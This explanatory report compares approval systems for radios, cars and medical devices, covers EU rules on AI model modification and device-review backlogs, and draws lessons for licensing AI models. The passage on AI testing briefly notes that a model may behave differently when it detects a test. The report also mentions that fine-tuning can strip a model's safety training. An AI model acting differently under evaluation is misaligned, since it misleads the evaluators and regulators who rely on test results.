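The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates radio in the United States. A badly designed transmitter can disrupt communications for people other than its buyer. The FCC also limits how much radio energy a phone may expose its user to.

Equipment takes one of two routes, depending on the technical rules that apply to it. A device that gives off radio energy only as a by-product, such as a computer monitor, generally needs just a supplier's declaration of conformity. The supplier tests the device, keeps the records and declares that it complies. The supplier does not have to use an accredited laboratory, though the FCC considered requiring one in April 2026 and decided not to for the time being.

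Phones, Wi-Fi routers and most other devices that transmit on purpose need certification. An accredited laboratory measures the device's radio output and writes a test report. The company applies to a Telecommunication Certification Body (TCB), a private certifier that reviews the report and decides whether to approve the device, a decision it may not outsource. The TCB sends its evidence to the FCC, which publishes the non-confidential parts, so competitors and researchers can examine the test results. Some later changes to the device need no new certification.

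The FCC decided to create this system in 1998 to move staff from processing applications to enforcing the rules. According to *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2026), an FCC order adopted on 30 April, there are 39 TCBs and 603 test laboratories. Of the TCBs, 23 are in the United States and 16 are in seven countries that have agreements with the United States to recognise each other's certifiers.

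Companies submitted about 2,332 applications a month for equipment authorisation in 2020 and just over 32,000 in all of 2021, according to the FCC's *Equipment Authorization System Update* (2022). *TCB Surveillance* (Tennakoon, 2023), a presentation to a workshop for certifiers, reports that authorisations fell from 31,328 in the first nine months of 2022 to 25,333 in the same months of 2023. The total for 2023 was 33,925, or about 135 per working day, according to the FCC's *TCB Surveillance* (2024).

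*FCC · Market Analysis* (2026), by the private company IB-Lenhardt, counted 43,131 certifications in the FCC's database for 2025. If this unofficial figure is right, certifiers handled 27% more work than in 2023, and each laboratory tested an average of about 70 devices.

Approval takes longer for new technology, because the TCB must get guidance from the FCC's engineers before approving a device whose test methods are not yet mature. The engineers examine the results, ask questions and can demand samples. The April 2026 order gives two figures for this work in 2025, 1,202 items and about 3,369 applications, and does not reconcile them. Based on these figures and IB-Lenhardt's total, somewhere between 3% and 8% of devices went through this process. The order also describes the wait as "several months" in one place and as typically two to six weeks in another.

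### Checks on devices after approval

Each telecommunication certification body (TCB) must retest a sample of the products it has certified, at least 5% for radio performance and 1% for the energy that a user's body absorbs. At the 2023 volume, the 5% minimum comes to about 1,700 devices a year. According to the FCC, one of the 39 TCBs missed the deadline for that year's sampling and two miscounted the approvals they had granted.

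These checks are weaker than one would expect from the numbers. The FCC acknowledged in *OET Seeks Comment on Revisions to Post-Market Surveillance Procedures* (2026) that most samples go back to the laboratory that first tested the device. A laboratory that made a mistake the first time may well repeat it, and one that cheated has an incentive to cheat again. TCBs can also request samples directly from the company, which could send a specially prepared unit. The FCC asked whether some devices should go to a different laboratory and whether testers should use devices "out of the box" instead of relying on the manufacturer's test mode.

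The FCC can also act against the companies themselves. In 2024 it proposed the maximum civil penalty against Eken, a Chinese maker of doorbell cameras, for false statements in the company's application. But the FCC has had trouble delivering legal papers to companies in some countries, which makes it hard to punish them after their products are sold.

Another weakness is that a TCB may approve a device tested by a laboratory with the same owner. The FCC considered restricting this and chose not to in April 2026, though it left the question open.

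### Laboratories tied to foreign governments

The rules on laboratory ownership are mainly about national security. An earlier order with the same title (2025), which the FCC adopted on 22 May 2025, barred any TCB, test laboratory or accreditation body that a "prohibited entity" owns or controls. Prohibited entities include foreign adversary governments and companies on several federal lists, and a 10% stake counts as ownership. Laboratories and certifiers must also report every stake of 5% or more in them.

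By the end of April 2026, 23 laboratories had lost recognition or failed to obtain it. One was UL-CCIC, a joint venture between UL and a Chinese state-owned inspection group. UL's stake did not exempt it from the ownership rule. The April order created a faster queue for new technologies tested in the United States or in countries that give American laboratories equal treatment. It also required laboratories and TCBs to disclose where their employees work. China's market regulator objected that the disclosure requirement broke world trade rules against discrimination, and the FCC rejected the argument.

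On 29 October 2026 the FCC voted to go further and exclude all laboratories and certifiers in countries that do not give American laboratories equal treatment, including China. According to ChinaTechNews' *FCC bans Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026), the ban should take effect in December 2028. FCC chairman Brendan Carr argued that laboratories see confidential designs, often months before a product goes on sale, and could steal them or let insecure equipment through.

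Carr also said that laboratories in China tested 82% of devices in 2025, and laboratories in the United States about 4%. The FCC no longer trusts the Chinese laboratories, and the two-year delay gives the industry time to build or find replacements. The cost and the effect on waiting times are not yet known. The FCC had earlier asked for views on a cheaper deterrent, a fee of perhaps $20,000 for each device tested in a country whose laboratories it does not trust.

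The same problem would be more serious with AI evaluators. A phone laboratory sees a design early, while an evaluator with full access to a model could copy the weights and have the product itself. Vetting the owners of AI testing laboratories would therefore improve security as well as guard against biased results, and it would reduce the number of laboratories available.

### What made high volume possible, and what AI testing has

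Written standards did the most to make high-volume testing possible. OSHA accepts a test standard if experts recognise that it gives an adequate level of safety, if it fits national codes, and if industry, users, consumers and governments had a say in writing it. Standards from certain established bodies also qualify. Because the standard already sets how hot a power strip may get, for example, the laboratory's engineer only has to measure the temperature.

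AI has few documents of this kind. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. An auditor can certify a company against it, but it sets no pass mark for a model. Large developers publish safety frameworks with thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but each company writes its own and can revise it. No widely accepted standard specifies, for example, how much help a model may give with a cyberattack before a laboratory should fail it.

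AI testing is more repeatable, at least in a narrow sense. An evaluator who puts the same questions to the same model weights many times, with the same settings, should get a similar average score each time, usually for far less money than a car crash test. However, scores can change a great deal with the wording of the questions, the tools the model can use and the effort testers put into drawing out its abilities. A model may also have seen the questions during training, or behave differently when it detects a test. Two competent teams can therefore reach different conclusions about the same model, which rarely happens when two laboratories test a power strip.

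Even a repeatable score may not measure how dangerous an AI model is. Engineers know how an overheated cord starts a fire, so a temperature limit protects people directly. The link between a model's good score on biology questions and a real attack is much less certain, since an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

OSHA could open UL's market to competing laboratories, which added testing capacity, because the rivals could run the same tests to shared standards. AI already has independent evaluators, including non-profit groups and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, but nobody recognises them for a defined list of tests the way OSHA recognises laboratories. If governments licensed many AI evaluators before agreeing on the tests, developers could pick the most lenient evaluator, as carmakers can with approval authorities.

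The FCC also saves work by letting suppliers confirm that their own low-risk devices comply with its rules. It can usually tell from a device's design, before testing, whether the device transmits on purpose. AI regulators could similarly use training compute to sort models before testing, but compute is a less reliable guide to risk because it misses small models with dangerous uses.

Under a system like the FCC's, most of a frontier model's risks would for now go through the slower process the FCC uses when test methods are immature. That process handles at most a few thousand cases a year, and a typical case is probably a mostly familiar device with one unfamiliar feature. For a frontier model, the regulator's engineers would have to work out how to test almost everything that matters.

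## When a changed product needs a new approval

An approval covers the product the testers examined, but companies keep changing their products afterwards. A carmaker sends new braking software to cars already on the road, and a phone company adds a frequency band to a model it has sold for a year. Every approval system therefore needs a rule for which changes the company can make alone and which must go back to a reviewer. If too many changes need review, reviewers spend their time on trivial ones and companies put off repairs, but if too few do, the product on sale gradually stops being the one that passed the tests.

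### How carmakers update approved software

UN Regulation 156 covers cars, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles whose software can change after they leave the factory. It entered into force on 22 January 2021 (UNECE, *UN Regulation No 156*, 2021). In the EU it has applied to all new vehicle types since July 2024, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from VCA, the British approval authority. Since July 2026 it has also applied to new complete vehicles if the manufacturer sends out updates that affect approved features after registration. Britain made it mandatory for new types from 1 June 2026 (VCA, *New GB Type Approval Legislation*, 2025).

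Most of the regulation deals with the company rather than with particular updates. VCA describes it as audit-based because the authority examines the company's procedures and interviews the people involved. These procedures make up the software update management system, which covers how the company prepares, checks, delivers and records updates. Under the text the UN (2021) adopted, the company needs a certificate for this system, valid for up to three years. The authority can check the system at any time and withdraw the certificate. If the certificate merely expires, the company's existing vehicle approvals remain valid.

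Each vehicle type then needs its own approval for how it handles updates. The authority or its technical service tests a vehicle to confirm that the company has done what its documents describe. For example, after a failed wireless update, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

Before releasing an update, the company must work out which systems the update could affect and whether any of them have type approval. It must also check whether the update adds, alters or switches on a function that the car did not have when the authority approved it. If so, the company checks whether the approval documents need changing and whether the old test results still cover the car. It records the answers for every update, including those it never reports, and an authority can ask to see them. The company therefore makes the first decision about whether a change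 needs a review, and the audit is the main reason to trust that decision.

Deciding whether a change needs a new approval can be difficult even for a headlamp. *Managing Software Updates for Smart Lights*, a trade editorial (Matha, 2026), gives the example of new camera software that changes when the high beams switch on automatically. A lighting regulation covers that behaviour, but the camera engineers may work in a different department from the lighting team. New suspension software can also change the aim of the low beams. Tracing these effects means closely tracking software across departments and suppliers, which Matha calls "a totally new way of working". The company then asks its test house whether the certificate needs updating.

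### Software numbers and extensions

The regulation uses the RX Software Identification Number, or RXSWIN, to connect the software in a car with the approval that covers it. The X stands for the number of a UN Regulation, so the identifier for steering, under Regulation 79, is R79SWIN. The company assigns it to all the software that matters for that approval, and an inspector can read it through the car's diagnostic port. The company also keeps a register of the software versions behind each identifier, with checksums, which are short codes calculated from the files and used to detect alterations.

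The company must change the number only when new software leads to an extension of the approval or a new approval. If a correction to a steering program does not affect the approved characteristics, R79SWIN stays the same.

When a change affects the approved type's technical performance or documents, the company must notify the authority that granted the approval. The authority can accept that the type still complies or demand a further test report. If it is satisfied, it extends the original approval to cover the changed product and informs the other countries that apply the regulation. EU law on whole vehicles also allows a revision, a simpler step for changes to the documents that need no new tests. If a change is too large for an extension, the authority must refuse to amend the approval, and the company has to apply for a new one.

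A software change alone rarely requires a new approval for the whole car, because software is not among the criteria that define a type. An update usually leads either to no filing or to an extension of the existing approval. This saves work, but a car's behaviour can change a lot over several years of updates.

The first version of Regulation 156 did not require every vehicle to carry software identification numbers (RXSWINs). A company could instead declare the software versions to the authority and update the declaration each time they changed. A revised version, the 01 series of amendments, introduces requirements for using the RXSWIN, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025). WP.29, the UN forum that writes vehicle rules, adopted it in November 2025 by 42 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*. Amendments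 of this kind take effect unless enough countries object within six months. GlobalAutoRegs dates another amendment from the same session to 4 June 2026, and the 01 series was probably on a similar timetable.

Officials are still working out what the change requires. According to a working paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, it requires a number for every approval that the company assesses during an update to registered cars, unless the company plans no updates for that system. At the same session, WP.29 also supported a change to its general guidance, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *RE3* (2025). Companies would give testers enough information to identify all the hardware and software that affect a test result, and the testers would attach it to their report, so later readers could tell which software the test car was running.

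A further proposal would put software provisions into 13 UN Regulations, including those on brakes and steering. It would let a company obtain separate approvals for the software in registered cars and in new ones, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026). A company needs this when the rules tighten or the factory changes a part, because old and new cars then need different software. The proposal would also let a company extend an approval for cars it no longer makes. The working party had not adopted the proposal by its September 2026 session. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) reports that the carmakers' association OICA doubted that every regulation needed its own provisions on the numbers and warned of circular references to Regulation 156.

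Splitting the company audit from the product approval has also caused problems. In a paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Germany said that assessment and enforcement were harder when one authority certified a company's update system and another approved the vehicle. Germany proposed that the same authority should do both. Britain warned in submitted comments of "huge consequences" for companies that use several authorities. An AI regulator that licensed companies and approved models through separate bodies could face the same dispute. More than five years after Regulation 156 took effect, governments agree on its principle but not on every part of how to administer it.

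### Three classes of change for radios

The FCC sorts changes by their effect on what a device transmits. Under the current federal rule, eCFR's *Changes in certificated equipment*, anyone can make a software change that does not affect radio emissions, such as installing a game on a phone, without a filing. For changes that could affect the radio, the rule defines three classes of "permissive change", which do not require a new certification.

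A Class I change does not worsen any characteristic reported to the FCC. If a company replaces a phone's plastic case and tests show the same radio performance, it does not have to file anything. A Class II change makes a reported characteristic worse but leaves it within the legal limit, as when a redesigned circuit board slightly increases stray emissions. The company must then submit test results for the affected characteristics and wait for an acknowledgement that the change is acceptable before marketing the changed phone under the old certification.

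Class III covers new software that takes a software-defined radio, in which software sets features such as frequency and power, outside the frequency range, power or signal type approved under the FCC's system. The company must show that the radio still complies, including with limits on human exposure to radio waves, and cannot load the software into devices before the acknowledgement. A radio that has already had a Class II change does not qualify.

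Changing the basic circuits that set a radio's frequency, or its maximum power rating, generally requires a new certification unless Class III applies. So does changing the device's identification. With limited exceptions, only the certification holder can make Class I and Class II changes, so the FCC knows which company is responsible for a modified device.

For Class II, the company compares the changed product with the characteristics reported at the initial certification. If it compared each version only with the previous one, ten small losses of performance could add up to a large one without any single change looking serious. An AI regulator would also need a fixed baseline, because a model that becomes slightly easier to misuse every month may be much easier to misuse after a year.

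The FCC created Class III, which kept the review before release but made it smaller, because its older rule did not suit software. *Software Defined Radios* (Federal Register, 2001) explains that under that rule, a company that changed an approved transmitter's frequency, power or type of emission had to apply for a new approval and wait for it. The FCC argued in its earlier proposal, printed in the Federal Register (2001), that a new class would simplify filing and avoid relabelling equipment whenever someone loaded new software.

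A rule about changes can make products less safe, as a recent FCC mistake shows. In October 2025 the FCC barred permissive changes to equipment on its Covered List, which names equipment that the government considers a national security risk. It then added foreign-made drones to the list in December and foreign-made routers in March 2026. Together these decisions would have stopped companies from sending security fixes to approved drones and routers that people already owned. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) lifted the ban on such fixes for drones in January, and the agency did the same for routers in March. In May, the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026) extended both waivers to at least January 2029 and added fixes that count as Class II changes, though companies must still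 file test results for those.

An AI developer may need to act within hours if users find a way to make a model give dangerous instructions. A licensing law could exempt urgent safety fixes from advance review and require a report afterwards. But developers could describe ordinary updates as fixes, so the regulator would have to check some of the reports.

### Approving future changes to medical software

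Radio and car reviewers look at a change after the company has designed it. In the United States, the FDA can approve changes to a medical device before the company makes them.

Many medical devices reach the American market through a 510(k), a submission showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the company later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it normally has to submit another. This rule suits a surgical tool that its maker redesigns every few years, but not software that improves whenever its maker trains it on more data.

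In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve predetermined change control plans. A company submits the plan with its device application, and the FDA reviews them together. Later changes that follow the plan need no new submission. The FDA published final guidance on plans for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

The guidance recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes the intended changes specifically enough for the FDA to judge them. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update, including the results the updated software must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

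The plan for software that marks possible bleeding on brain scans might allow the company to retrain it on images from two additional brands of scanner. The protocol could require a test on scans from hospitals that supplied no training data, and forbid release if the new version missed more bleeds than the original. If the company met those conditions, it could release the update at once. The plan would not cover detecting tumours too, because that would change the device's intended use. If the company made a change that needed FDA review without following the plan, it would be selling a device without the necessary authorisation.

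A plan replaces several reviews with one harder review, because the FDA has to decide whether the proposed tests would catch a bad update that nobody has built yet. It manages this by keeping plans narrow. In 2023 the FDA and the British and Canadian regulators published joint principles that a plan should be "focused and bounded", meaning limited to particular changes within the device's original purpose.

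The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,200 in 2025, but only a small minority, probably some dozens, had an approved plan. Most of the listed devices are older than the guidance, which partly explains the low number. With so few approved plans, the FDA has little evidence about how well updates made under them perform, or whether companies follow their protocols.

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk AI systems, such as some hiring software. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment. But if a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

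### The EU's one-third rule for general-purpose models

General-purpose AI models come under a separate part of the AI Act, and the EU does not approve them before release. The provider, usually the company that developed the model, has duties that include producing technical documentation and a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, have heavier duties.

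In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission gave an indicative threshold for when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model. The threshold is met if the modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original.

Suppose a developer releases a model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). A common approximation for training compute is six operations per weight per token, so the original model took about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10^24, operations to train. One third of that is 2.1 × 10^24.

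A hospital now fine-tunes the model on 50 million tokens of clinical notes in three passes. This takes 6 × 70 billion × 150 million, or about 6.3 × 10^19 operations, which is 1/100,000 of the original compute and about 1/33,000 of the threshold. To become the provider, the hospital would have to train on roughly 5 trillion tokens, a third of the developer's total.

If the hospital cannot find out or estimate how much compute the developer used, it applies a fallback threshold. This is one third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, and one third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22, for other general-purpose models. The hospital's fine-tune used about 1/500 of the lower threshold.

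A company whose modification crosses the threshold takes on duties for that modification only, such as documenting the additional training data. If the original model has systemic risk, the company must also assess and reduce those risks and notify the Commission. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications were likely to cross the threshold at the time, but it expected the number to grow.

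The guidelines treat the original developer differently. A model's life begins with its main training run, and further work by the same developer on the result counts as part of the same model. A monthly update built this way therefore does not create a new model, but the developer must keep the documentation current.

The one-third rule works well for assigning legal responsibility. A modifier can calculate whether it will be responsible before it starts, without any tests, and thousands of small companies avoid paperwork meant for large developers. But the rule measures how much work went into a modification, while a regulator deciding whether to review the model again would want to know how much its behaviour changed.

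### Why a changed model is harder to judge

Carmakers can often trace the effects of an update because cars consist of separate systems with documented connections. A language model has no comparable divisions, and further training adjusts weights that contribute to many unrelated abilities. Training a model to write better discharge letters may therefore also affect how it answers chemistry questions. Research from 2025 and 2026 has found that even light fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. A reviewer cannot safely infer the effect of a fine-tune from its size or subject, and would have to test the modified model.

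A developer can rerun thousands of automated questions in hours, so a licensing law could require the full set after every change. Testing by specialists costs more because they spend days or weeks trying to draw dangerous abilities out of a model, and a regulator could not expect that every month. Someone would have to decide when the automated results justified calling the specialists back.

A system can also change while its weights stay the same. Developers usually give a model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that it receives before the user's question. Changing the prompt can make the model refuse more or fewer requests. Connecting the model to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, lets it act on its answers. A model that could only describe a software flaw may then be able to test an attack. These changes use no training compute, so the one-third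 rule does not cover them.

The FCC's rule for software-defined radios comes closer, since it also covers software that changes the circumstances in which the radio operates. An equivalent rule for AI might require testing when a developer adds a new tool, even if the model is the same. It would have to specify which tools require testing, because a calculator and unrestricted internet access create very different risks. Chinese regulators make a related distinction by applying a lighter procedure to services built on a model that a company has already registered.

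A checksum can confirm that two copies of a model's weights match, but it changes after even the smallest adjustment to them, while an RXSWIN, the identifier for a car's approval-relevant software, changes only when the approval does. A regulator would probably need both kinds of identifier, as well as a record of the system prompt, the tools and any filters that check the model's answers. For a hosted model, the regulator would also need access to the developer's servers to confirm which combination customers are using, whereas a car can be checked with a reader at any garage.

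Frequent updates make this harder. If a developer changes a model every month and a review takes three months, three updates will be under review at any time. By the time the regulator approves one, the developer will have replaced it. Developers could combine their changes into fewer, larger releases, but customers would then wait longer for fixes and improvements.

### A monthly update and a hospital's fine-tune

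None of the three product systems was designed for language models, so applying them to AI takes some judgement. Suppose a regulator has approved the 70-billion-weight model after testing how well it resists harmful requests. The developer then trains it a little further every month, mainly to make it better at programming. The hospital fine-tunes the model on clinical notes and uses the result to draft discharge letters.

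Under a rule like Regulation 156, the developer would make the first assessment of the monthly update. Since training can affect any behaviour, the developer could rarely be confident that the old test results still covered the model. Most updates would therefore need an extension, although the regulator might accept automated results for many of them. The hospital is more like a company that turns another manufacturer's van into an ambulance. Under the EU's multi-stage procedure, that company needs approval for its own stage and is responsible for any approved systems it modifies, so the hospital would need a review too.

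Under the FCC's classes, the monthly update would need no filing if every result was at least as good as the one reported when the regulator approved the model. If the model had become easier to misuse but was still within the limit, the developer would have to file results and wait. The hospital does not hold the approval, so either the developer would have to file the hospital's change or the hospital would have to get its own certification.

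A change control plan could cover the monthly updates in advance if the developer kept to the planned kinds of training and passed the agreed tests. Adding a tool that let the model control a computer would probably fall outside the plan. The plan could cover the hospital's fine-tune only if the developer had described that kind of customer tuning and set tests for it. Otherwise the hospital would need its own submission.

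Under the EU's actual rule, neither change leads to a new review or a new provider. But if the hospital used the model for diagnosis instead of drafting letters, medical device law could apply to the resulting product.

| Rule | Developer's monthly update | Hospital's fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156 | Usually an extension, because old results may no longer apply | Review of the hospital's own stage |
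| FCC permissive changes | No filing if no reported result gets worse; otherwise test results and a wait | New certification, unless the developer files the change |
| FDA change control plan | No new review inside the plan; new submission outside it | New submission, unless the plan covers tuning by customers |
| EU one-third rule | No new review | No new review |

The differences become large with many models. If ten developers each updated twenty models monthly, they would make 2,400 changes a year. A system based on extensions might have to consider most of them, while a system based on plans would need about 200 initial reviews plus the exceptions. Neither figure includes customers' fine-tunes, which already exist in very large numbers and could require review under three of the four rules.

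Alternatively, a regulator could examine fine-tuning once, before the original model's release. Testers would try to remove the model's safeguards and strengthen its dangerous abilities through fine-tuning, then base the approval on the worst version they could produce. OpenAI did something similar before releasing its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025. It trained versions for biology and hacking and concluded that even these stayed below its own threshold for high risk. Testing this way would let a regulator approve a model without reviewing most customers' fine-tunes, but the result depends on how hard the testers try. It also becomes less reliable as training methods improve, which matters most for open-weight models.

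## Records of delay and backlog at approval bodies

An approval system needs enough reviewers for both new products and changes to products it has already approved. The EU's medical device system is the clearest recent example of one with too little capacity.

### The EU's queue for medical device certificates

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), makers of most low-risk devices, such as sticking plasters, certify their own products. Makers of riskier devices, such as pacemakers, need a certificate from a notified body. The maker chooses and pays the notified body, which audits the maker's procedures for designing and making devices. For the riskiest devices, the notified body also examines the technical and clinical evidence for each product.

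The EU adopted the MDR in 2017, after a French company had made breast implants with industrial silicone. The regulation requires more clinical evidence than the old rules did, and it applies to devices already on sale, so companies had to replace thousands of old certificates. It also made every notified body apply for a new designation under stricter rules. The EU had about 80 notified bodies for medical devices in the early 2010s and fewer than 60 by the end of the decade. *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025), published by the notified bodies' association Team-NB, reports that only 18 had a designation under the MDR at the end of 2020, months before the regulation took effect in May 2021. The number had risen to 52 by 2025, according to Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026).

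The table gives running totals since about 2020, when the first notified bodies were designated. The totals come from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which surveys all the notified bodies for the European Commission.

| Date | Applications received | Certificates issued | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
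| October 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 | 6,130 |
| October 2023 | 17,846 | 5,599 | 12,247 |
| June 2024 | 25,987 | 8,900 | 17,087 |
| June 2025 | 32,920 | 14,831 | 18,089 |
| February 2026 | 32,898 | 18,010 | 14,888 |

Total applications fell slightly at the end because a few notified bodies changed how they count. The difference in the last column is only a rough guide to the backlog, because it includes applications that companies withdrew or notified bodies refused, and because one application can lead to several certificates. About 30% of the applications (9,724) concerned changes to devices that already had a certificate, so changes take up a large part of the system's capacity.

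Most notified bodies typically take more than a year to issue a certificate. Among those that had issued certificates covering both a company's procedures and a product, 51% typically took 13 to 18 months and 41% took longer. For certificates covering procedures alone, 62% took 13 to 18 months and 30% took six to twelve months. These periods begin when the company and the notified body sign a contract, which happens within two months of the application in 65% of cases.

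### Extended deadlines and discontinued products

The MDR originally let companies rely on certificates issued under the old rules until May 2024 at the latest. In November 2022, more than 17,000 of these certificates were due to expire by the end of 2024, according to BioWorld's *Survey of EU notified bodies shows backlog of device applications still growing* (2022). Notified bodies had issued fewer than 2,000 certificates under the MDR, so hospitals risked losing access to devices they had used for years.

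In March 2023 the EU moved the deadlines to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others. To qualify, companies generally had to apply for a new certificate by 26 May 2024. The extension prevented an immediate shortage but added to the queue at notified bodies, which received 5,563 applications between February and June 2024, more than twice as many as in the previous four months.

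New MDR applications to Team-NB's members then fell by 21%, from about 6,400 in 2024 to 5,000 in 2025, based on the differences between the yearly totals in Team-NB's figures. In 2025 the members cut their device assessment staff by 8% and their subcontractors by 21%, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*. Team-NB expects submissions to keep falling until legislators vote on a reform of the regulation, probably because companies hope for easier rules. It also estimates that a new reviewer needs 12 to 18 months of training. If companies submit their remaining applications shortly before the 2027 deadline, notified bodies will not have time to replace the staff they let go. Team-NB's members would benefit from a steady flow of work, which may bias its account, but their staff cuts are hard to explain without a drop in work.

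Some companies have dropped products instead of paying to certify them again. More than half of EU device companies have reduced their product ranges, according to a study by the consultancy EY that Eglovitch cites. The French Sénat quotes a Commission figure that 60% of health professionals faced a risk of shortages between 2022 and 2024. Neither figure measures how many patients went without treatment. Companies also discontinue old products for commercial reasons, and they have an interest in blaming the regulation. Notified bodies withdrew 1,090 certificates in 2025, for reasons that included failed assessments, company closures and the end of production.

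The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) concluded that the regulation was making devices safer and the system more transparent, but at a high and often disproportionate cost, according to the reform proposal it accompanied.

### The reform proposed in December 2025

The European Commission's proposal would end the fixed five-year life of certificates, accept more kinds of clinical data and put some devices in lower risk classes, according to RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR*. It would also create lighter rules for well-established technologies. The Commission expects savings of €3.3 billion a year, including €2.4 billion in administrative costs, according to EU Reporter's *EU moves to fix failing medical and in vitro device rules* (2025).

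A separate draft would give notified bodies 30 days to process an application, 120 days to audit the company's procedures, 90 days to assess the product and 15 days to make a final decision, according to Casus Consulting's *December news*. These limits total 255 days, or about eight months, compared with the 13 to 18 months that is typical now. Notified bodies could still pause these limits in some circumstances, so the actual time could be longer.

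TÜV-Verband, the German certifiers' association, objected in *Medizinprodukte* that the reform would largely abolish unannounced audits and put patients at risk. Its members earn money from audits, but an announced audit would be a poor way to catch a manufacturer that switches materials, as the French implant maker did.

In March 2026 the law firm Simmons & Simmons expected legislators to adopt the reform of the EU's medical device and diagnostics regulations by the summer (*EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR*, 2026). They did not, and on 25 November Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the European Parliament would vote in December. Parliament's public health committee has adopted its position (Pharmazeutische Zeitung, *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*), which keeps most of the Commission's proposal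 (RAPS, *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). Parliament and the national governments still have to agree on a text. The Commission had hoped they would do so by the end of 2026.

### Why queues lengthen near full capacity

A review office can seem to be coping and then fall far behind after a small increase in work. The simplest mathematical model of a queue explains why. In this model, a single reviewer handles applications one at a time, in the order they arrive. Let u be the share of the reviewer's capacity in use, and let one unit of time be the length of an average review.

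A new applicant has to wait for everyone ahead to finish, so if there are N applications ahead on average, including the one under review, the mean wait W equals N. Under Little's law, the average number of applications in a system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one spends there. Applications arrive at a rate of u per unit of time, and each spends an average of W + 1 units in the system, waiting and then being reviewed, so N = u(W + 1). Combining the two equations gives W = u/(1 − u).

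| Share of capacity in use | Mean wait, in review times | Mean wait if a review takes three months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 3 months |
| 80% | 4 | 1 year |
| 90% | 9 | 2 years 3 months |
| 95% | 19 | 4 years 9 months |

Raising reviewers' workload from 80% to 95% of their capacity increases the work by less than a fifth but makes the wait almost five times as long. Reviewers who are nearly always busy have little spare time to catch up after a busy month, so the delay carries over into the following months.

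The model assumes that applications arrive randomly and independently, at a constant average rate. It assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are shorter than average and a few are very long. It also assumes that no applicant gives up waiting and that the queue has settled into its long-run average. If every review took the same time, the mean wait would be half as long.

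When ten reviewers share one queue at 95% of capacity, the mean wait is about 1.7 review times, compared with 19 for a single reviewer at the same load, because each application goes to whoever is free first. Much of this advantage is lost if each reviewer can handle only one kind of product. Notified bodies have this problem, since each can certify only the kinds of device in its designation. A regulator that split AI reviewers into separate teams for biology, hacking and other risks would have the same problem.

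Real queues can also be worse than the formula predicts. Applications arrive in bunches before a legal deadline, as they did in May 2024. When applications arrive faster than reviewers can process them, there is no stable average. An office that receives 110 applications a year and completes 100 reviews adds ten to its backlog annually.

Short waits therefore require reviewers who are idle part of the time. A government can decide to pay for this, but a private certifier that charges by the file has less reason to keep staff it doesn't currently need.

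### How user fees shortened American drug reviews

In the 1980s American drug companies commonly waited more than two years for the FDA to approve a new drug. Congress paid for the reviewers out of general taxation, and their number had not kept pace with the work. In 1992 the Prescription Drug User Fee Act made companies pay a fee for each application, starting at $100,000. The fees had to add to Congress's funding rather than replace it, so they paid for additional staff. In return the FDA agreed to decide 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority applications within six, with the targets phased in by 1997.

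The number of FDA staff reviewing drugs rose from about 1,300 in 1992 to about 2,300 a decade later. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. For drugs approved between 2001 and 2010, Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2012) found that the FDA's median first review took 303 days, compared with 366 at the European Medicines Agency and 352 in Canada.

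The fees were probably not the only cause. A 1995 report from the same auditors found that the average approval time had already fallen from 33 months for applications submitted in 1987 to 19 months for those submitted in 1992. The Act also introduced more money and firm targets together, so their effects are hard to separate. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and colleagues (2003) found that review times depended on how many staff the FDA had, not on whether taxes or fees paid for them. If they are right, a government could get the same speed by paying for staff with taxes, without making its regulator depend on the industry's money.

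The FDA's dependence on industry fees has grown. The fee for a drug application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in the 2026 fiscal year. Fees now bring in more than $1 billion a year and cover about two thirds of the cost of drug review. Congress has to renew the fee programme every five years, and the FDA negotiates the terms with the industry beforehand. This gives drug companies regular influence over the agency's targets, though a company cannot choose its regulator the way European device makers can choose a notified body.

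### What slow and fast drug reviews cost patients

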